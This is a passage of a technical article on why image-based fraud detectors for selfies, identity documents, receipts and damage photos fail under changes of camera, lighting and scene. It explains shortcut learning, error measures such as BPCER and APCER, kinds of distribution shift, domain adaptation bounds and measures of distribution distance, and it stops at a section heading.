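# Robustness of image-based fraud detectors to changes of light, camera and scene

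## What image-based fraud detectors do and how a change of camera or light reaches them

An image-based fraud detector is a computer vision model that estimates whether a picture is genuine evidence of what it seems to show. Banks use these models to check the selfies and identity documents of people who open an account online. Insurers, shops and delivery platforms use them to check receipts and photos of damaged goods. The model gives each picture a score. If the score is above a fixed threshold, the system treats the picture as an attack, meaning an image submitted to deceive. Otherwise it treats the picture as bona fide, meaning that an honest user submitted it and it shows what it seems to show.

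Developers train the model on labelled examples of both classes, captured with particular phones, rooms and lamps, but customers later use the system with other phones and in other rooms. The light, camera, scene, procedure and image processing behind a picture make up its capture setting. Most detectors rely on fine detail such as faint texture, noise and small colour errors, all of which the capture setting affects. An honest customer can therefore fail the check because of their phone or lighting.

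### The detection tasks

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) divides a remote identity check into document validation, comparison of the selfie with the portrait on the document, and presentation attack detection, which has to establish that a live person was in front of the camera. In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows the camera an artefact, such as a tablet playing a video of the victim. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Yu, Zhao and Lei, 2022) surveys the cues that reveal these artefacts. Paper and glass are flat and reflect light differently from skin. Copies lose fine skin texture and shift in colour, and a screen may add moiré, the coloured ripples seen in photos of monitors. A good mask has the depth and often the texture of a face, so researchers turned to the faint, regular change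 in skin colour caused by the pulse to detect masks.

Documents raise a similar problem. A fraudster who has only a picture of someone's identity card can display it on a laptop and photograph the screen, or print it on glossy paper and photograph the print. Both photographs are recaptures. According to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a screen typically leaves moiré and a print leaves halftone, the pattern of dots a printer uses to mix colours. *Learning Feature Disentanglement and Dynamic Fusion for Recaptured Image Forensic* (2022) lists cruder clues, such as the edge of the device, reflections on the glass or a mouse pointer. Privacy law makes real identity cards hard to share, so *Receipt Replay OOD* (2026) uses shop receipts instead, with 497 photos of original receipts and 804 photos of receipts on screens.

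In the remaining tasks, the deception is in the picture's content. Someone may paste another face into a portrait, which can leave warped geometry or a seam where the two images meet, according to *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026). On a receipt, the fraudster may change one digit of the total. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports that detectors of forged documents respond to inconsistent text, font rendering and layout, and *ForensicHub* (2025) describes a public collection of scanned receipts on which a neural network has rewritten some of the text. For damage photos, *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) gives the example of an image generator adding a realistic dent at a chosen place on an intact car.

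Financial Express reported in April 2026 that a customer of an Indian delivery service received one cracked egg, used an image generator to make the whole tray look cracked, and got a full refund. The same article cites the British insurer Admiral, which recorded 71% more fraud in 2025 than in 2024 and partly blamed AI software. That figure covers fraud of every kind, and Admiral has an interest in the subject, so it is weak evidence of how many false images insurers receive.

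Das and colleagues distinguish presentation attacks from injection attacks, in which the fraudster feeds a forged file straight into the upload channel. Because no camera photographs a print or a screen in an injection attack, the file has no halftone or moiré patterns for a detector to find.

### From the scene to the score

An honest customer might photograph her face at a kitchen table in the evening, while an attacker photographs a screen showing a picture of the same face. Both images go through the same steps, and each step can add to or remove the difference between them.

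Under a weak lamp, fewer photons reach each pixel, so random noise makes up a larger part of the signal. The phone compensates with a longer exposure, which blurs movement, or by amplifying the signal, which also amplifies the noise. The direction of the light also matters. Yu and colleagues describe a method that detects flat prints and screens by their even brightness, since a real face has relief and shading. Soft light from straight ahead removes much of that shading, which makes a genuine selfie look more like a print. Another method measures mirror-like reflection, which is stronger from glass than from skin, but a lamp shining on a pair of spectacles can also produce it.

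The attacker's image has passed through two lenses, one for the original portrait and one for the photo of the screen. *Domain Generalized Recaptured Screen Image Identification Using SWIN Transformer* (2024) lists the extra blur as one of the signs of recapture and notes that it persists even when the second camera focuses correctly. But cameras also differ in how much they blur any picture, so a model trained on originals from good phones may mistake an original from a cheap phone for a copy.

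Moiré arises at the sensor when a camera photographs a screen. The screen's pixels form a regular grid, as do the colour filters over the sensor, and the two grids interfere to produce a coarser pattern, as *AIM 2019 Challenge on Image Demoireing* (2019) explains. In one dimension, if the image of the screen's grid repeats every 1.05 sensor pixels, the two grids realign every 1 / (1 − 1/1.05) = 21 pixels, and broad bands cross the picture. If the attacker moves the phone closer, so that the screen's grid repeats every 1.2 sensor pixels, the bands shrink to 6 pixels. Real patterns have two dimensions and three colours, and they depend heavily on the geometry between screen and camera, as *Towards Efficient and Scale-Robust Ultra-High-Definition Image Demoireing* (2022) describes. *UniDemoiré* (2025) adds that changing the lens's focal length can make the pattern appear or disappear, and that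 the screen's pixel layout also changes it. Moiré can therefore be missing from an attacker's photo by accident, and it can appear in a genuine portrait, for instance from a finely woven shirt. It also doesn't reveal whether a face on the screen is real or generated, since *Through the Lens* (2025) shows it in photos of both.

The phone's image processor then works on the raw signal. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) lists the usual steps as removing noise, filling in the colours that each sensor pixel did not record, balancing white, adjusting tone, sharpening and perhaps zooming. Noise removal may erase the faint pattern of a print along with the sensor noise, and it may also smooth real skin until it resembles a print. Sharpening adds bright and dark rims along edges, which can look like the border of a pasted region. Many phones also merge several exposures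 into one picture. Some phones now use a generative network for zoom and night photography. The network can add content that was not in the scene, so a genuine night photo of a document could contain strokes that are not on the document.

How much this processing matters in practice is uncertain. Keuper and Keuper (2025), in *Deepfakes*, photographed identical scenes in good and poor light with an iPhone 13 mini. One detector of generated images, which analyses the frequency content of a picture, classified all of the well-lit photos as real but only half of the dim ones. The test used only a few dozen pictures, and the accuracy of other detectors did not drop. In a much larger follow-up, *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran twelve detectors of generated images on 9,115 phone photos from the web, which they assumed were real because of the camera data in the files. For ten of the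 twelve, the false-alarm rate varied by less than 8 percentage points with scene brightness, but one detector, AIDE, flagged 24.6 points more in very low light. Phones with heavy neural processing caused more false alarms than phones without it for two detectors and fewer for four, with no clear difference for the other six. Almost none of the photos came from phones released after 2020, so the study did not test the newest processors. The effect seems to depend on the detector and on which traces it has learned.

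After the phone produces the picture, software compresses the file. JPEG compression divides the picture into small blocks and discards much of the finest detail in each, including noise and halftone. Upload services often resize and compress the file again. Gazis and colleagues point out that this second round can hide the obvious marks of an edit and can also introduce new marks, such as unusual compression patterns. A genuine receipt forwarded through two messaging apps also carries the marks of repeated compression.

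Finally, the system crops the picture and shrinks it to the model's input size. For several of the detectors that von Stryk and Keuper tested, that size is 224 by 224 pixels, far below the resolution of a phone photo. Shrinking the picture by a factor of four turns the 21-pixel bands of the earlier example into bands of about 5 pixels, which survive. The 6-pixel ripple would shrink to a period of 1.5 pixels, but a pixel grid cannot represent a period shorter than 2, so a careful resize averages the ripple away. The same attack, photographed from slightly closer, therefore loses its trace before the picture reaches the model. The crop can also vary between phones. Howard and colleagues used Apple's face-detection software on an iPhone and Google's on two Android phones, and the two programs cropped the face differently.

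The scene also affects how the model itself responds. Stehouwer, Jourabloo and colleagues (2020), in *Noise Modeling, Synthesis and Classification for Generic Object Anti-Spoofing*, trained a network to tell photographed objects from photographed screens and found that it tended to mistake patterned carpet for an attack and to accept smooth, reflective surfaces as real.

### Shortcuts

Some of these errors occur because the model has learned to recognise the camera rather than the attack, not because a trace is faint or missing. Suppose a company collects 1,000 attacks and 1,000 bona fide photos for training. The contractor who stages the attacks always uses phone A, and the volunteers who take the bona fide photos all use phone B. A model can separate the two sets perfectly by recognising the noise of phone A, and it will do equally well on test images set aside from the same collection.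 In use, such a model rejects every honest customer who uses phone A and accepts every attacker who uses phone B.

Such a feature is a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with fraud. The association need not be perfect. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 attacks and 100 of the 1,000 honest photos came from phone A, and the rest came from phone B. Labelling every phone A image as an attack and every phone B image as honest would be correct for 90% of the images. If customers and attackers were equally likely to use either phone, the same rule would be correct only half the time.

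A network can easily recognise which camera filmed a video. Stehouwer and colleagues filmed 24 everyday objects with seven cameras, both directly and from six screens, taking care to avoid reflections, screen edges and differences in brightness. They then trained a network to identify both the camera and the screen, with "no screen" as a seventh option. It identified the camera correctly in 87.6% of the videos and the screen in only 43.2%, against about 14% for a random guess in either case. They think the sensor's noise hides the screen's noise. Pictures from the iPod, the lowest-quality camera, looked more like attacks, while those from the Google Pixel, the highest-quality one, looked less like attacks. The network still separated real objects from screens well, but the training and test videos came from the same cameras and screens, so the result does not show whether it would do so with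 an unfamiliar phone.

Shortcuts can also come from sources other than the camera. Yu and colleagues report that face models trained only on the two labels easily learn to rely on the frame of the screen or the background of the room. *Receipt Replay OOD* records whether a hand is visible in each photo, because hands could appear more often in one class. Keuper and Keuper note that in some benchmarks of generated images, only the real pictures had been JPEG-compressed.

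Work on fake voices offers a useful way to distinguish a shortcut from plain unfamiliarity. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) treats a change of recording conditions as something that harms almost any model, including one that has learned the right features. A shortcut harms a model selectively, when a condition that used to accompany the label no longer does. Write Z for the real trace of the fraud, C for the recording conditions and Ẑ for what the model has encoded. A sound detector then satisfies

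Ẑ ⊥ C | Z

which means that, once Z is fixed, Ẑ carries no further information about C. The way to check is to change C and leave Z alone. In the example of the two phones, the company would photograph the same print with A and with B. Both phones occur in the training data, so if the score jumps, unfamiliarity cannot be the reason.

### Error measures

Let s be the score of an image, with high values for suspected attacks, and t the threshold. The system can go wrong in two ways:

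BPCER(t) = P(s > t | bona fide)

APCER(t) = P(s ≤ t | attack)

BPCER, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, is the share of bona fide images that the system wrongly classes as attacks. APCER, the attack presentation classification error rate, is the share of attacks that it wrongly classes as bona fide. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) uses the same definitions but scores images in the opposite direction, which matters when comparing papers. Howard and colleagues also count a system's failure to respond to an honest selfie as an error, since the customer does not get through. *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026) defines APCER separately for each kind of attack instrument. This is sensible because a detector that stops every print but accepts half of the masks would look tolerable on average.

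A higher threshold lowers BPCER and raises APCER, so neither rate means much without the other, and several measures combine them. The half total error rate (HTER) is their mean at a stated threshold. The equal error rate (EER) is their shared value at the threshold where they are equal. AUC, the area under the curve of detected attacks against false alarms, is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random bona fide image. *Flow Augmentation and Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) computes AUC by moving the threshold through its whole range, so the result does not depend on any one threshold.

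This independence can mislead when the capture setting changes. Imagine ten bona fide images and ten attacks with scores from 0 to 100. Nine of the bona fide images score 40 or less, three of them between 31 and 40, and the tenth scores 60. Nine attacks score between 62 and 80, and the tenth scores 45. With the threshold at 50, each class has one error. Now a new camera adds 20 points to every score:

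| | Old camera, threshold 50 | New camera, threshold 50 | New camera, threshold 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPCER | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| APCER | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| HTER | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| EER | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AUC | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The order of the images has not changed, so the AUC stays the same. The EER also stays at 10%, because it is calculated at a newly chosen threshold. But a system that keeps its old threshold rejects four honest users in ten. In practice, systems use a threshold set in advance. The vendors in the test by Howard and colleagues had set theirs to wrongly reject 1% of honest users, and low light raised the odds of such an error about fourfold. A research paper that reports only AUC or EER on images from a new camera leaves out the errors caused by keeping the old threshold.

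The data used to set a detector's threshold can affect its results more than anything in the picture. Von Stryk and Keuper tested UnivFD, a detector of generated images built on CLIP, a large pretrained model of images and text. They set its threshold at the point of equal error on two different collections, one with older generated images and one with images from a recent mixture of generators. With the first threshold, UnivFD flagged only 0.2% of the 9,115 real phone photos, but it also missed practically all of the recent generated images. With the second, it flagged 39.1% of the same photos.

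### Kinds of distribution shift

Statistics has a general description for all this. Let x be an image and y its label, attack or bona fide. The source is the setting in which developers gathered the training data, and the target is the setting in which the system works. A distribution shift exists whenever

P_source(x, y) ≠ P_target(x, y)

The joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y), and researchers usually classify a shift by which factor has changed.

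Under covariate shift, the mix of images P(x) changes, but the probability P(y | x) that a given image is fraudulent stays the same. For example, a parcel insurer's customers photograph more of their damaged boxes outdoors in summer. Bright pictures become more common, but any given picture is as likely to come from an honest claim as before. The model may still make more mistakes, because it was trained on few such pictures.

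Label shift is a change in P(y), the share of submissions that are attacks, while the distribution of images within each class stays the same. Suppose a refund trick spreads on social media and attacks rise from 1% to 5% of 10,000 claims. BPCER and APCER do not change, because each is measured within a single class, but the share of alarms that are correct does. With a BPCER of 2% and an APCER of 10%, the system at first flags 90 attacks and 198 honest claims, so 31% of its alarms are correct. After the rise, it flags 450 attacks and 190 honest claims, so 70% are correct.

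Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), which means the same picture now has a different correct answer. For example, a shop that used to print its receipts starts to e-mail them. Photos of a receipt on a screen once came almost entirely from fraudsters, but now honest customers send them too. A recapture detector still spots screens as well as before, but it now also flags honest customers.

For fraud detection, it is often more practical to separate changes in how honest users capture images from changes in what attackers do. A capture shift comes from a change of capture setting while the kinds of attack stay the same. For example, a bank that trained its model on selfies from bright offices might open the service to people at home in the evening, while fraudsters keep using prints and tablets. An attack shift comes from kinds of attack that were absent from training, such as a silicone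 mask presented to a model whose training attacks were all prints.

The two divisions do not correspond exactly. A new camera can change P(y | x), which makes the shift a concept shift rather than a covariate shift. Suppose nine out of ten pictures with very smooth skin used to be prints. If a new night mode makes the skin of thousands of honest customers look just as smooth, a picture with smooth skin becomes more likely to be honest than not. A remedy that assumes a constant P(y | x) would then rest on a false premise.

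Real cases mix the kinds of shift further. Das and colleagues mention attackers who use displays with very dense pixels to make the pixel grid less visible. A new phone with such a display can change both the camera that honest customers use and the screen that attackers photograph in the same month. A change of procedure can also cause several shifts at once. Financial Express reports that platforms have begun to require photos taken inside their own app, to keep out images from elsewhere. The app processes and compresses photos in its own way, which causes a capture shift for everyone. Some fraudsters may give up, which shifts the labels. Others may start to photograph their edited pictures from a screen, which is a new kind of attack for a model trained on uploaded files. If errors rise after the launch, it is impossible to tell from the total which of these changes is responsible.

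## What theory says about errors on images from a new setting

A company that takes a detector into a new setting usually has many labelled images from the old setting but only unlabelled ones from the new one, so it has to infer the new error rate from what it can measure in the old setting. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) derives an upper limit on the new error rate, and much of the later work on adapting models starts from that limit.

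### The Ben-David bound

Take a class H of models, for example all the detectors that one network design can become with different weights. For a model h in H, let ε_S(h) be the share of source images that it classifies wrongly, and ε_T(h) the share of target images. The bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The quantity d, called the HΔH-divergence, depends on how often two models disagree with each other:

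d(S, T) = 2 · max |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)|, over all pairs h, h′ in H

Half of d is therefore the largest change, from source to target, in how often two models in the class disagree. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single model in the class achieves, and h* denotes that model.

A numerical example shows how the proof works. Suppose the detector h is wrong on 2% of source images, while h* is wrong on 1% of source images and 3% of target images, so λ is 4 percentage points. Wherever h and h* disagree, one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 2% + 1% = 3% of source images. If ½ d is 10 points, they disagree on at most 3% + 10% = 13% of target images. The detector h can be wrong on a target image only if h* is wrong or the two disagree, which happens on at most 3% + 13% = 16% of target images. The formula gives the same total, 2 + 10 + 4 = 16.

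The developer of a fraud detector already measures the source error, using labelled images held back from training. The divergence rises when detectors that agreed on the old images start to disagree on the new ones. For example, one detector might rely on moiré and another on skin texture, and they might disagree on 2% of pictures from the old phones. If a new phone smooths skin heavily, the texture-based detector starts to flag honest selfies, and disagreement rises to 30%. The increase for this pair alone means that ½ d is at least 28 points. Counting disagreements takes no labels, so a company can estimate the divergence, at least roughly, from unlabelled images.

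λ depends on whether one rule can work in both settings. Consider the shop that starts to e-mail its receipts. Suppose photos of screens make up 30% of the training images, all of them attacks, and 20% of the live images, all of them honest. If the screens look the same in both settings, any model that flags them is wrong in the target and any model that accepts them is wrong in the source. λ is then at least 20 points, however much data the shop collects. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that when λ is large, training on the source alone offers no hope of a good model for the target.

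### Why the bound rarely predicts an error rate

The shop uses one detector, but the divergence is a maximum over every pair of models in the class. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that the divergence reaches its highest possible value when the class can separate source images from target images perfectly. Suppose H contains a network that flags a picture exactly when it comes from the new phone, and another that never flags anything. The two agree on every source image and disagree on every target image, so ½ d is 100 points and the bound allows any error rate. If the first network recognises the new phone only 90% of the time and mistakes 10% of the old phones' pictures for it, ½ d is still at least 80 points. The camera-recognition experiment by Stehouwer and colleagues showed that such networks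 are easy to train.

The bound also needs an allowance for sampling error, because nobody observes the true divergence. With m unlabelled images from each setting, Ben-David and colleagues add

4 √[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

where δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension of the class, meaning the largest number of images that its models can label in every possible way. With a million images from each setting, a δ of 5% and a modest v of 1,000, the allowance is 68 points. Modern networks have a far larger v.

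Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, add that nobody can estimate λ without labels from the target, and that computing the divergence is feasible only for simple classes of models. They list 25 published bounds of this kind and found that none of the original papers had calculated its bound in full. They then calculated four bounds on two tasks, recognising digits and reading chest X-rays, and mixed the data so that the theoretical assumptions held. All four bounds on the error exceeded 100%. Some became informative only after Breitholtz and Johansson set aside part of the labelled data to choose a reference network close to the final one. Even then, the guarantee covered the average of many slightly varied copies of the network, not the single network a company would use.

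The bound is therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting how often it will. The true error may be far below the bound, so a high bound doesn't prove that the detector will fail.

### Reweighting the training images

Under covariate shift, where P(y | x) stays the same, a company can calculate the target error exactly from source data. The method is importance weighting, which gives each source image the weight

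w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

An image that is three times as common in the target as in the source gets a weight w(x) of 3. The weighted average of the source errors then equals the target error, because p_source(x) · w(x) = p_target(x).

Suppose 20% of a parcel insurer's training photos were taken outdoors, but 60% of its summer photos are. Outdoor training photos then get a weight of 60/20 = 3, and indoor ones get 40/80 = 0.5. If the detector is wrong on 6% of outdoor photos and 1% of indoor ones, its source error is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%, and the weighted estimate of its summer error is 0.2 × 3 × 6% + 0.8 × 0.5 × 1% = 4%. The insurer can also use these weights in training, so that errors on outdoor photos count more.

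The calculation depends on the summer photos being the same kind of outdoor photo as those in the training data. It also depends on the link between image and label staying the same, and Breitholtz and Johansson note that no statistical test can confirm this. In the example where night mode smooths honest customers' skin, the weighting would give the old prints more influence and make the detector more likely to flag honest customers.

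Rare images cause a second problem. If only 10 of 10,000 training photos were taken outdoors but half of the live photos are, each of the ten gets a weight of 500. One mistake among them adds 500/10,000 = 5 percentage points to the estimated error. Breitholtz and Johansson derive a version of the bound for weighted images, in which the largest weight multiplies the allowance for sampling error. The largest weight in their two tasks was about 11 because of how they mixed the data.

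Weighting the source images can fail altogether when the camera is new. If the source and target samples are the same size, an image's weight is also the probability that it comes from the target divided by the probability that it comes from the source. If every source image can be recognised as an old phone's with 99.9% probability, each gets a weight of about 0.001. Images that look as if the new phone had taken them would get high weights, but the training data contains none, and weighting can only change how much existing images count.

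One of the bounds that Breitholtz and Johansson examine has a separate term for target images with no counterpart in the source. This term is the share of such images multiplied by the worst possible error on them. Suppose a new camera produces 30% of the live images, the training set contains nothing like them, and the weighted error on the other 70% is 4%. The overall error could then be from 2.8%, if the detector gets all the new images right, to 32.8%, if it gets them all wrong.

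### When indistinguishable features do harm

One way to reduce the divergence is to train a network whose internal features look the same for source and target images. Developers usually do this by training it against a second network that learns to recognise the setting from the features. If this succeeds, the divergence between the source and target features is small, and the source error can be small too. But λ is now the error of the best model that works from the features, and it may be much larger than it was for the original images.

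Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with a single number x in place of an image. In the source, x lies between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 if x is above −½. In the target, x lies between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 if x is below 1½. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is right in both settings. If we add 1 to every source value and subtract 1 from every target value, both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the features match perfectly. But the upper half now has label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target, and the lower half is the other way round. Any answer a model gives for a shifted value is therefore wrong in exactly one of the two settings, so a model with no source errors is wrong on every target value.

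In fraud detection, the equivalent would be a network that matches the new phone's genuine selfies with the old phone's attacks. Alignment does not rule this out, because it uses no labels from the new phone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general limitation that making two sets of images look alike cannot create labels where the source has no information.

A difference in the share of attacks makes harm unavoidable. Developers often balance their training data, so suppose attacks are 50% of it but only 1% of live traffic. If the features have the same distribution in both settings, the detector flags the same share q of images in both. The share of wrong decisions in a setting is at least the gap between the share flagged and the true share of attacks, so

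ε_S ≥ |q − 50%| and ε_T ≥ |q − 1%|

The two error rates sum to at least 49 percentage points for any value of q. A detector that makes no mistakes on the training data flags 50% of it, so it also flags 5,000 of every 10,000 live submissions. Only 100 of the 10,000 are attacks, so at least 4,900 of the 9,900 honest customers fail the check.

Zhao and colleagues prove a more general limit, which also covers features that match only partly:

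ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ [D(labels) − D(features)]²

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the source and target distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The limit applies when the labels differ at least as much as the features. For attack shares of 50% and 1%, D(labels) is about 0.53, so the limit is about 14 points if the features are identical. Counting directly gives 49 points, and Zhao and colleagues say that their limit is not always the tightest. In their example with the numbers between 0 and 1, half of the labels are 1 in both settings, so the formula gives a limit of 0, even though the errors always sum to 100 points.

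They also trained such networks on four pairs of digit collections. Accuracy on the target rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source kept rising. The theory predicts this pattern when the digits occur in different proportions in the two collections. The collections also differ in other ways, but further runs on artificially unbalanced data showed a similar decline.

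*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that combine feature matching with low source error "fundamentally flawed" when label shares differ. A developer can avoid the 49-point limit by removing some attacks from the training data, or giving them less weight, until they make up 1% of it. But this requires a good estimate of the share of attacks in live use, and the network can still match the wrong images.

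### A fixed threshold and a small change in scores

A detector can also fail in a new setting without losing any of its ability to rank images. Assume that bona fide scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that attack scores follow one with mean 4 and the same spread, and that the threshold is 2.33. Then a new camera adds 1 to every score, or subtracts 1:

| | Old camera | All scores 1 higher | All scores 1 lower |
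|---|---|---|---|
| BPCER | 1.0% | 9.2% | 0.04% |
| APCER | 4.7% | 0.4% | 25.1% |
| Share of all decisions that are wrong, with 1% attacks | 1.0% | 9.1% | 0.3% |
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

A one-standard-deviation rise in the scores of honest images multiplies false alarms by nine because the threshold is in the upper tail of their distribution, where few scores lie. As the distribution moves up, a much larger share of the scores exceeds the threshold.

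When the scores fall, the share of wrong decisions drops from 1.0% to 0.3%, even though the share of attacks missed rises from 5% to 25%. Honest customers make up 99% of the traffic, so a small drop in the false-alarm rate among them outweighs the extra missed attacks. The Ben-David bound also uses error rates calculated over all images together. If 1% of submissions are attacks, a detector could miss every attack and still meet a guarantee that the target error is at most 1%.

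If the camera moves all scores up by 1, raising the threshold to 3.33 restores both original error rates. But a camera may affect the two classes differently. Suppose its noise removal makes honest skin look more like a print and raises only the honest scores by 1. The AUC then falls to 0.983, and a threshold of 3.33 brings BPCER back to 1% but raises APCER to 25%. The bank could find this threshold from unlabelled scores in either case, since nearly all traffic is honest. But because the honest scores are identical in both cases, the bank cannot tell from them whether the system now misses 5% of attacks or 25%.

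### Equal test scores and different behaviour

The same training data and network design can produce many different models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out images from the training setting. The model a developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training images.

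Underspecification differs from an ordinary shortcut. In the example where phone A took most of the attack photos, recognising the phone improved the training score, so any well-trained model would tend to do it. With underspecification, different rules fit the training data equally well. Suppose every training photo of a screen shows both moiré and the edge of the device. One run produces a detector that relies on the moiré, the next run one that relies on the edge, and both are right on 99% of the test images. If the company then introduces an app that crops the edge away, only the detector that relies on the moiré keeps working, and the company could not have identified it from the original test results.

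D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photos from ImageNet, a large collection of photos of everyday objects, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photos barely predicted its accuracy on the altered ones. When they changed the brightness instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Larger networks with more pretraining were more accurate on the altered photos, but their accuracy still varied more on those than on ordinary photos.

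The same team also ran a medical test that is closer to a change of phone. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photos of the retina, and tested them on a type of camera not used in training. The AUC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, and smaller samples make results vary more, but a statistical test that allowed for the sample sizes still found a difference (p = 0.007). Relative to the true rates of disease, two of the copies gave almost identical probabilities on each of the four familiar cameras, but clearly different ones on the new camera. In a fraud system, a threshold that suited one copy could therefore be wrong for the other.

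These experiments did not include fraud detectors, but the mechanism is not specific to retinas or everyday objects, and fraud detectors also learn from data in which several cues occur together. If a vendor retrains its detector, an earlier good result on a new phone is weak evidence that the new version will do well on that phone, even if both versions get the same score on the old test set.

### What requires data from the target

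Source data alone cannot determine how many errors a detector will make in a new setting. Unlabelled images from the new setting help only under further assumptions. For example, two banks could receive exactly the same set of selfies with very smooth skin. At the first bank they are honest pictures taken in night mode, and at the second they are photographed prints. A detector that flags all of these selfies is always wrong at the first bank and always right at the second, but any method that estimates its errors from the images alone must give both banks the same estimate.

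Researchers have nevertheless developed methods that estimate a model's error rate from unlabelled images, for example from how confident the model is. Rosenfeld and Garg compared four of them on eleven image benchmarks, none of them about fraud. For models trained without feature alignment, the estimates were off by 7 to 11 percentage points on average, and they were too low in 70% to 88% of cases. The shortfall tended to grow as the true error grew.

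Their own method is more cautious. It trains a second model to agree with the detector on source images and disagree as much as possible on target images. If the second model, which they restrict to a simple form, still disagrees little on target images, they consider a high error there unlikely. The most conservative version of the resulting upper limit held in every test, but it differed from the true error by 28 points on average for models trained without feature alignment. A tighter version was off by 15 points and held in 99% of those cases. For models trained with adversarial feature alignment, the tighter version held in only 75% of cases, because such training suppresses the differences that the second model relies on.

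The method assumes that the true labels are no worse for the detector than the critic's labels. Rosenfeld and Garg defend this by arguing that nobody chooses the target images to defeat the model. That is plausible for honest customers with a new phone, but fraudsters choose their images to get past the detector, so the assumption is much weaker for APCER than for BPCER.

A bank can learn more from a small set of labelled images than from any of these bounds. If it takes 300 honest selfies with the new phone under representative conditions and the detector flags none, the bank can be 95% confident that BPCER is below about 1%, because a detector with a BPCER of 1% would have only a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of flagging none. To estimate APCER, the bank also has to stage attacks in front of the new phone, and the result applies only to the kinds of attack it stages.

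## Measuring the difference between training and deployment images

A bank that has only unlabelled selfies from a new phone can measure how much they differ from the training images, test whether chance could explain the difference, and identify individual images that look unfamiliar. It is less clear whether any of these results predict the detector's errors.

### Distances between two sets of images

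Most methods compare images by their features rather than their pixels. An image's features are the list of numbers that an inner layer of a neural network computes from it. The network may be the fraud detector itself or a general-purpose model.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of images within each set with their similarity across the two sets. The similarity comes from a kernel, for example

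k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

which is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, set σ to the median distance between images in the pooled sample. For source images x and x′ and target images y and y′,

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 between two selfies from old phones, 0.55 between two from the new phone, and 0.40 between one of each. Then MMD² = 0.60 + 0.55 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.35. If both sets came from the same distribution, the three averages would be about equal and MMD² would be close to 0.

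*Understanding Cross Domain Presentation Attack Detection for Visible Face Recognition* (2021) points out that MMD does not distinguish bona fide images from attacks. If attacks make up half of the training data but 1% of live traffic, MMD can be large even when the phones are the same. Other distances between whole sets of images have the same weakness. Because nearly all live images are bona fide, a bank can reduce the problem by comparing them with only the bona fide training images.

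The Fréchet distance summarises each set by the mean μ of its features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together:

d = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is now the standard deviation. If the new phone moves the mean from 0 to 1 and widens the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5, the distance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Two sets with the same means and covariances have a distance of 0 even if their distributions have different shapes, so the distance can miss a few very odd images.

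A third method is to train a classifier to tell source images from target images. Rabanser and colleagues split both sets in half, trained the classifier on the first halves and measured its error ε on the second halves. The proxy A-distance converts this error into a distance:

d_A = 2(1 − 2ε)

The distance d_A = 2(1 − 2ε) is calculated from the error rate ε of a classifier trained to tell training images from deployment images. It is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 if it makes no mistakes. For example, a bank takes 1,000 selfies from old phones and 1,000 from the new one, and trains the classifier on half of each. If the classifier is wrong on 150 of the remaining 1,000, then ε is 15% and d_A = 2(1 − 0.30) = 1.4. This distance is a practical substitute for the divergence term in the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, because it requires one trained classifier instead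 of a maximum over all pairs of models. If the classifier is poorly trained, the measured distance will be too low.

### Tests for a difference

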